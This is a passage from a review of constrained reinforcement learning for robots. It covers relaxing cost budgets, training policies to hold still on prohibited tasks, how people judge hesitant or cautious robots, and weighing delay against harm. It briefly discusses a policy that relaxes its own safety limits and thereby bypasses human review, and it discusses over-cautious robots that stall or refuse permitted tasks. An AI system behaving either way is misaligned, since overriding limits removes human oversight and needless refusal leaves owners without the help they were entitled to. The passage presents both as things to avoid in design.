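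Ding and colleagues prove that two algorithms of this kind converge, assuming Slater's condition only for the relaxed problem. With several constraints, the designer can also set a separate penalty for relaxing each one, such as a much larger penalty for the limit on touching a hot stove than for the limit on bumping into doors. But setting a penalty means deciding how much reward justifies a given amount of harm, a decision that a budget was supposed to make unnecessary. If the designer doubles every reward and leaves $\kappa$ unchanged, training will produce a policy that does more harm.

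### Teaching a safe way to stop

If a task is forbidden, or turns out to be unsafe partway through, the robot needs something safe to do instead. Liu and colleagues retrained a policy to hold the arm still when a task is prohibited, and also tested it on tasks already under way. The original policy began the task, and the retrained policy took over either shortly after the gripper first closed or about halfway between that point and completion.

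Refusing at the start was a poor predictor of stopping later. One comparison policy had learned to refuse by returning the arm to its resting position. When it had control from the beginning, it never turned on a prohibited stove. When it took over early, the stove came on in 97.5 percent of episodes, and when it took over halfway, the stove came on in every episode. In a task with a bottle, it never completed the prohibited placement, but 65 percent of halfway takeovers ended in an incident such as a drop.

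The averages over three groups of LIBERO tasks were:

| Policy | Prohibited task completed after takeover | Drops and falls after takeover | Permitted tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| Trained to return to rest | 11.6% | 4.1% | 87.8% |
| Trained to hold still | 1.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% |

The training examples have to cover the whole task. When Liu and colleagues used only examples from before the gripper closed, the policy still refused from the start, but it completed the prohibited task after 99 to 100 percent of takeovers. The same number of examples spread over the whole task lowered that rate to 0.6 percent.

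The lack of incidents is partly due to the choice of tasks, since Liu and colleagues included only tasks in which a simple scripted hold prevented both completion and incidents. In two of the three groups, held objects moved an average of about 1.3 cm with the scripted hold and 3.1 cm with the trained policy. A supervising program that has already identified a task as prohibited could therefore use the scripted hold without retraining. The trained policy is more useful when nothing else on the robot can detect the prohibited instruction.

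The learned hold could also weaken with time. In one bowl task, the gripper was still touching the bowl in 72.5 percent of halfway takeovers after 220 steps, but in only 32.5 percent after 440. Holding still is also not always safe. Liu and colleagues note that an unstable object, or contact that has already begun, may require a controlled movement such as putting the object down or backing away. Their experiments don't cover those responses.

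### Who should decide

The tests for the four situations also help determine who should act. If training has failed, a policy that meets the budget exists, so nobody should relax the budget. If the sensors or brakes are inadequate, the developer can improve them or restrict the robot to easier places.

If the cost function forbids a legitimate task, raising the budget is a poor fix. Suppose pressing a part into place takes 15 steps of contact and the budget is 2. A budget of 17 would let the robot finish, but it would also permit 17 steps of contact with someone's hand. A better fix is to exempt contact with the part, up to a stated force, and keep the budget of 2 for all other contact.

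A real conflict remains when every way of doing the task causes some harm, as when a robot can reach a person who has fallen only by knocking over furniture. The decision should involve the people who would bear the harm. An owner can reasonably accept scratches on their own table, but cannot reasonably accept a risk of injury on a visitor's behalf. It is more appropriate for a regulator or workplace safety officer to set the limit on injury risk.

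The main argument for relaxing a limit during training is that designers often set limits without knowing whether any policy can meet them. Ding and colleagues add that the safety constraints used in training differ from those on a real robot, which are difficult to model. The amount of relaxation also shows which limit is hardest to meet, and violations in simulation do not injure anyone.

However, the algorithm cannot distinguish a real conflict from its own failure to learn. If poor training leaves the cost at 6 when a cost of 1 is possible, the method relaxes the budget to cover the whole difference, and the result looks like a reasonable compromise. Wagner and colleagues also argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, and the same objection applies to a limit that training can relax for enough reward.

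Relaxation is therefore easier to defend as a diagnostic in simulation, with a ceiling on $u$ and no relaxation for the most serious harms. A person can then check whether a planner does better, and approve or reject the relaxed budget before anyone uses the robot. A policy that relaxed its own limits in someone's home would bypass this review and accept the most extra harm when the reward for doing so was highest.

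## How people judge hesitant and cautious robots

A robot that stops to avoid a collision makes somebody wait and may look confused or incompetent. A CMDP accounts for these effects only if the designer includes them in the reward or the cost. User studies show that people infer a lot from a robot's pauses, speed and distance, but most of these studies test scripted or planned movements rather than policies trained under a cost budget.

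### Hesitation as a signal

When two people reach for the same object, one often hesitates halfway, and the other takes this as an offer to go first. Moon, Parker and colleagues (2011), in *Did you see it hesitate?*, studied which features of an arm's trajectory convey hesitation. Moon (2012), in *What should a robot do?*, then identified a characteristic acceleration pattern in recorded human hesitations that a robot arm could reproduce. People recognised the robot's movement as hesitation, both when watching it and when working beside it. But in a shared task, the gesture did not significantly change people's opinion of the robot or the team's performance, compared with the abrupt avoidance movements typical of industrial robots.

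Moon's *Negotiating with robots* (2017) describes a later version that did better. This program reacts to the person in real time, so the two can settle who goes first through their movements. It ended conflicts sooner and significantly improved task results without endangering the person. *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* (2021) also reports positive results for this program compared with a robot that simply stops. The earlier gesture probably helped less because it showed that the robot had noticed the conflict but left open who should go next.

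### Pauses that nobody designed

A trained policy may also pause because penalties early in training were too harsh or because its safety critic triggers too soon. People interpret these pauses too, even though nobody intended them to communicate anything.

In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm carry a cup along one fixed path with different timings. They first asked 61 online participants to describe the robot in their own words. Many used words such as "careful" and "deliberate", or "hesitant" and "indecisive". The researchers took the first kind to mean low confidence but high ability, and the second to mean low confidence and low ability.

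In a second experiment, 40 online participants rated four versions of the movement, fast or slow and with or without a pause, on seven-point scales. The table gives partial eta squared, calculated from the published F statistics. This is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains, after setting aside the variation due to other factors:

| Rating | Effect of pausing | Effect of speed |
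|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.29 | Not significant |
| Confidence | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Naturalness | 0.29 | 0.01, not significant |
| Positive disposition | 0.13 | Not significant |

Pausing lowered all four ratings, while moving slowly clearly lowered only confidence. The effect sizes are approximate, because the paper reports 163 error degrees of freedom and a repeated-measures analysis of 40 people would normally have 39. The difference between the effects of pausing and moving slowly is still large, which suggests that a policy that slows down early and keeps moving will look more competent than one that drives at full speed and then stops.

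An online test like this can isolate the effect of timing, because the path is the same each time. It can't show how people react when they are waiting for the cup or standing within the arm's reach.

Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, designed four robot arm movements to look confident, curious, hesitant and fearful, and showed animations of them to 55 people online. In the hesitant movement, the arm paused five times and drew back 5 cm three times. Asked to describe this movement in their own words, participants most often wrote "confused". When they then chose from six answers, 34 called it hesitant and 14, about a quarter, called it fearful.

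The researchers then changed one feature at a time. Retreats had the strongest effect: 54 of the 55 viewers thought an arm that drew back five times looked more hesitant than one that drew back once. Longer pauses and slower acceleration also made the arm look more hesitant. Among viewers who chose one of the two movements, the split was 36 to 5 for longer pauses and 37 to 5 for slower acceleration. If the same holds for robots on wheels, a policy that paces between two positions would give people the clearest of these signs of hesitation.

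### When a pause carries information

A pause is useful to an onlooker if it is more common when something is wrong. Let $H$ be a hesitation, $F$ a failed attempt and $S$ a successful one. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(F\mid H)}{P(S\mid H)}=\frac{P(H\mid F)}{P(H\mid S)}\cdot\frac{P(F)}{P(S)}$$

Suppose a robot fails in 20 percent of attempts, and pauses in 80 percent of its failures but only 10 percent of its successes. Seeing a pause multiplies the odds of failure by eight, which raises the probability from 20 to 67 percent, so it makes sense for a person to step in. If the robot instead pauses in half of its failures and half of its successes, the probability stays at 20 percent after a pause, and the person may help unnecessarily or learn to ignore the robot.

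By this definition, accidental hesitation can be readable if the policy pauses where it is likely to fail, but designers shouldn't rely on this. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), which presents a dataset of hesitant movements taught by dancers, summarises an experiment by Julian Hough and David Schlangen in which observers judged a robot's uncertainty more reliably when its designers had made it express uncertainty through its actions.

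Developers could test whether a trained policy's pauses help people predict if the robot will finish its task by cutting recorded episodes just after the first pause and asking viewers to guess the outcome. If viewers do no better than they would by always guessing the more common outcome, the pauses are not helping them.

### Slowing down beside a person

Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, tested caution in a real robot arm with 111 participants. The controller plans a short way ahead, keeps the arm away from the person's predicted hand position, and ensures that the arm can always stop before a collision. Each participant experienced four versions, in which the arm either slowed down or sped up while avoiding them and kept either a short or a long distance.

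People rated the arm as more hesitant when it slowed down (an average of 2.54 on a four-point scale) than when it sped up (2.24). The difference is modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations (p < 0.001). They also rated the slowing arm as weaker, more fragile and rougher, but the results for fragility (p = 0.029) and roughness (p = 0.037) could easily be due to chance, since the researchers tested ten scales. Distance had no significant effect on the ratings the paper reports, and neither distance nor speed changed how demanding people found the interaction.

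The ten scales did not directly measure whether participants felt safe, so the ratings don't justify speeding robots up around people. A person can think an arm looks confident and still not want it nearby. Lopez and colleagues name perceived safety and trust as subjects for future work. *But where are you going*, by researchers at Amazon, cites earlier studies in which faster robots caused more anxiety and a higher workload, especially at close range.

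How a safety system intervenes may matter as much as how cautious it is. The motor-racing study *Safety with Agency* compared two learned filters with 83 people in a driving simulator. A last-resort filter takes over completely, but only when the car is about to leave the set of safe states. The smoother filter builds on the rule

$$h_{t+1}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,h_t$$

where $h$ is the safety margin and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Among the actions that satisfy the rule, it picks the one closest to the driver's own. With $\alpha=0.2$, a margin of 10 can fall to 8 at the next step, then to 6.4, then to 5.1. The filter therefore begins to correct the driver earlier but by smaller amounts.

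Drivers reported more control, comfort and satisfaction with the smoother filter than with the last-resort one, and the smoother filter was at least as robust. Compared with no filter, it improved safety and satisfaction without reducing the sense of control. So people accepted a filter that restricted them sooner, as long as it did so gradually. But they could feel the filter change their own driving, whereas someone watching a household robot might not notice the difference.

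### Whether more caution keeps helping

*Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024) reviews earlier research on industrial arms and concludes that people feel safer when the robot keeps farther away and moves more slowly. It adds that the best speed depends on the robot's size and the person's experience with robots.

In *CALM* (2026), participants could stop a robot as it approached them. Of the 41 people, 39 named distance as a reason for stopping it, 35 its speed and 29 its sound. By the same calculation as before, the position of the robot's arm explained about a third of the variation in comfort ratings, compared with about 1 percent for the difference between two room layouts. People were most comfortable with the arm in a position called Vertical and least comfortable with one called Straight. A rule about how the robot holds its arm while driving might therefore improve comfort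 with little or no loss of time, unlike a rule that keeps the robot farther from people.

Extra caution may stop helping at some point, but these experiments are poorly suited to finding that point. Lopez and colleagues compared only two distances. Suppose comfort on a five-point scale is 3 at half a metre and 4 at one metre, then falls back to 3 at two metres because the robot seems to be avoiding people. An experiment comparing half a metre with two metres would find no effect of distance. Finding the peak takes at least three levels of caution, and preferably five or six.

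Limited evidence suggests that a robot can keep too much distance from people. In *Online Context Learning for Socially Compliant Navigation* (2024), 12 people shared a room with a real robot running several navigation methods. The learned policy's reward included a term for social distance, which made the robot begin to move aside very early. In interviews, participants said this was not how they expected a mobile robot to behave. They rated the robot as similarly considerate under all the methods, but with 12 people, a comparison between two methods would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

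In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) compared two automatic controllers on a real wheeled robot. Both treat people as sources of a repelling force. The second bases that force on projected time to collision, the distance to a pedestrian divided by how fast the gap is closing. Pedestrians found the second controller more comfortable, but it made the robot move more slowly.

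Pedestrians were even more comfortable when a person drove the robot by remote control. The ratings suggest that this was because the human driver moved the robot more smoothly. If so, smoother movement could have made pedestrians more comfortable around the automatic robot without slowing it down or keeping it farther away.

### Robots that always give way

A robot that stops for everyone can be easy to exploit. In a hypothetical example, a pedestrian who steps in front of a delivery robot saves 2 seconds if it gives way and loses the equivalent of 10 seconds if it doesn't. Cutting in benefits the pedestrian on average when the chance $p$ that the robot gives way satisfies $2p>10(1-p)$, or $p>0.83$. If the robot always gives way, everyone who has learned this has a reason to cut in. Five people a minute, each causing a 4-second stop, would keep the robot stopped for a third of the time.

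Field observations show milder forms of this behaviour. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes early studies in which children interfered with a robot's movement after discovering they could play with its sensors. In *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), a hidden operator drove a robotic rubbish bin among the public. Many people deliberately ignored the bin when they did not want it to approach, and some tried to lure it over with rubbish. A hidden operator lets researchers study reactions to behaviour that no program can yet produce, but people may react differently to a real policy's delays and mistakes.

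These observations don't show how often people exploit a yielding robot, or whether they do so more as they get used to it. An experiment could send the same robot along the same pavement for several weeks, vary how readily it gives way, and count how often people step in front of it. Training in simulation can easily miss the problem if simulated pedestrians behave the same however often the robot yields. The measured success rate will then overstate how often the robot would succeed where people learn that they can always go first.

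Since a robot must not threaten to hit people, it has to discourage exploitation in other ways. It could keep moving slowly where that is safe, or take turns, as in Moon's negotiation experiments. Making its intentions clearer would also help. *Walking with Robots* notes that when a driverless car stops in the road, other people may not know whether it is giving way. In a survey for *External Human-Machine Interface on Delivery Robots* (2021), 98 of 125 people who had encountered delivery robots agreed that the robots' navigation was ambiguous, but this result doesn't distinguish excessive yielding from other kinds of confusing movement.

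Some people help robots that get stuck. Passers-by in Tallinn freed delivery robots from snow, and *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* notes that this has raised concerns about unpaid work for the companies. *More than just a Tool* (2024) reports interviews with 12 people about their encounters with delivery robots. Four thought the robots were not capable enough for their job, and one said this made them feel more obliged to act.

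A success rate can include deliveries in which a stranger had to free the robot. A collision cost can also leave out the harm done by a stopped robot, which touches nobody but may block the pavement for someone in a wheelchair. Recording human interventions and the time a robot spends blocking a path would account for both problems.

### Mistakes, refusals and requests for help

People expect a robot to be useful enough to justify having it around. Participants in *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026), who imagined robots built into rooms, warned that a slow or clumsy one would cause more frustration than it relieved. Because the robots were imagined, this shows what participants expected more than how they would behave after a month of use.

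More evidence is available on robots that make mistakes. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), 80 participants worked with a robot that varied in competence and in how attentive it was to them. On average, they rated the competent robot 7.03 for competence and the less competent one 5.5. But attentiveness seemed to protect emotional trust. Among participants with an attentive robot, 79 percent reported high emotional trust when it was less competent, and 81 percent when it was competent.

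The way a robot presents itself can also change how people judge its failures. *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026) compared a robot that appeared to be a single agent with versions that seemed to contain several, all with the same planned failures. It found no evidence that ratings of competence and trust declined across tasks for the single agent, although overall competence ratings were lower for sorting and arranging objects than for a task in which the robot motivated the participant.

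These results apply only loosely to an over-cautious policy, because refusing a task is different from making a mistake. An owner may think a robot is sensible if it refuses to carry a knife and explains why, but may think it has broken down if it stops beside the knife without explanation. People's reactions to a robot that asks for help are also hard to predict. *VADER* (2024) points out that people may see such a robot as collaborative, or as less competent than one that simply gives up.

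Ratings collected after one session can't show whether people will keep using a cautious robot. In a home trial, researchers could record how often the owner repeats a refused request, does the task by hand, or stops asking for that kind of task. The last of these is easy to miss because the robot's success rate will rise if the owner gives it only easy tasks.

### Putting a price on delay

Ratings of comfort or hesitancy don't convert directly into a cost budget, because they don't show how a fall of 0.3 points on a four-point scale compares with a broken cup. Asking people to choose between robots would be more useful. Suppose one robot takes 60 seconds to fetch a mug and bumps into something on one trip in 50, while another takes 75 seconds and bumps into something on one trip in 200. Someone who likes them equally accepts 15 more seconds per trip to avoid 0.015 bumps, so that person would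 wait about 1,000 seconds to avoid one bump.

With a price like this, a designer can compare policies trained under different budgets. Let $T$ be the average time, $C$ the average number of bumps and $F$ the failure rate. If avoiding a bump is worth $h$ seconds and avoiding a failure is worth $f$ seconds, the total burden in seconds is

$$T+hC+fF$$

The following invented values use $f=300$, roughly the time it might take a person to do the failed task:

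| Budget | Time | Bumps per trip | Failures | Burden if $h=1{,}000$ | Burden if $h=5{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 60 s | 0.020 | 5% | 95 s | 175 s |
| Medium | 75 s | 0.005 | 6% | 98 s | 118 s |
| Strict | 110 s | 0.001 | 15% | 156 s | 160 s |

The loose budget is slightly better at the lower time value assigned to avoiding a bump, and the medium budget is clearly better at the higher one. The strict budget is best only when avoiding a bump is worth more than about 15,500 seconds, or 4.3 hours. Weighing bumps against time in this way is reasonable when they scuff furniture, but not when they cause injuries.

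People may dislike more about a robot's delays than the total time they add. *But where are you going* cites evidence that a movement's total time may matter more to observers than its exact speed profile. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, however, pausing affected ratings far more than speed did. Both findings can be true if they concern different judgments, such as how long a task feels and how capable the robot looks. A designer could therefore measure pauses separately from total time.

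SafeVLA takes 60 extra steps on the long SafeLIBERO tasks, which adds 3 seconds if each step lasts 50 milliseconds, as in LIBERO. People might not notice the delay if it were spread evenly over an episode of about 25 seconds, but they would probably see three one-second stops with the gripper above a mug as hesitation.

A CMDP could include a second cost of 1 for every stop longer than a second. The robot might then learn to creep forward instead of stopping, which would probably look better to onlookers. But it would also be discouraged from waiting for a child to pass, so stops near a moving person would need an exemption. Another cost could apply whenever the projected time to collision falls below a level that people find uncomfortable. Jafari and colleagues note that projected time to collision correlated with how safe pedestrians felt around e-scooters, and their robot estimates it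 with an onboard depth camera.

### Reactions to policies trained with safety costs

Some robot-learning papers include human comfort in training without asking people whether they are comfortable. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) formulates robot walking as a CMDP and defines comfort as staying within a set of states meant to avoid disturbing people nearby. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) includes personal space in the reward and leaves a study of human preferences to future work. A policy can meet either definition and still make people uneasy, for instance by moving aside so early that they wonder what is wrong.

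A few studies have measured people's reactions to related systems. *Safety with Agency* tested a learned filter that corrected a human driver rather than a robot policy. *Online Context Learning for Socially Compliant Navigation* tested a learned policy on a real robot, but with a distance term in the reward and no constraint budget. In *RLSLM* (2025), 30 university students and staff in virtual reality rated their comfort with a navigation policy that combines reinforcement learning with a rule-based model of how people move around each other. The study compared this policy with two other navigation algorithms, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of any one part of the training. Virtual reality also removes the risk of collision, which might make people more tolerant of a robot that comes close.

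The SafeVLA, SafeDojo and ShieldVLA experiments measure completed tasks and violations but not people's reactions, so they don't show whether a household would notice that the constrained policy is safer, or would mind if it were slower. In *SoNIC*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used constrained reinforcement learning to train a robot to move among pedestrians and ran the policy on a real robot, so the technology exists to test people's reactions directly.

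A test of how people judge a policy's caution would use one robot, one set of tasks and several policies that differ only in their budget for constraint violations, including a reward-only baseline. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) has a suitable design. Its 61 participants either rode on a casualty-evacuation robot or stood nearby as bystanders, and each experienced a cautious, an urgent and a human-controlled mode twice in random order. Replacing these modes with policies that have different budgets would show whether the people a robot serves and bystanders prefer the same level of caution. If the average difference between two policies' ratings were only 0.3 standard deviations of that difference, detecting it with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 90 people in each role.
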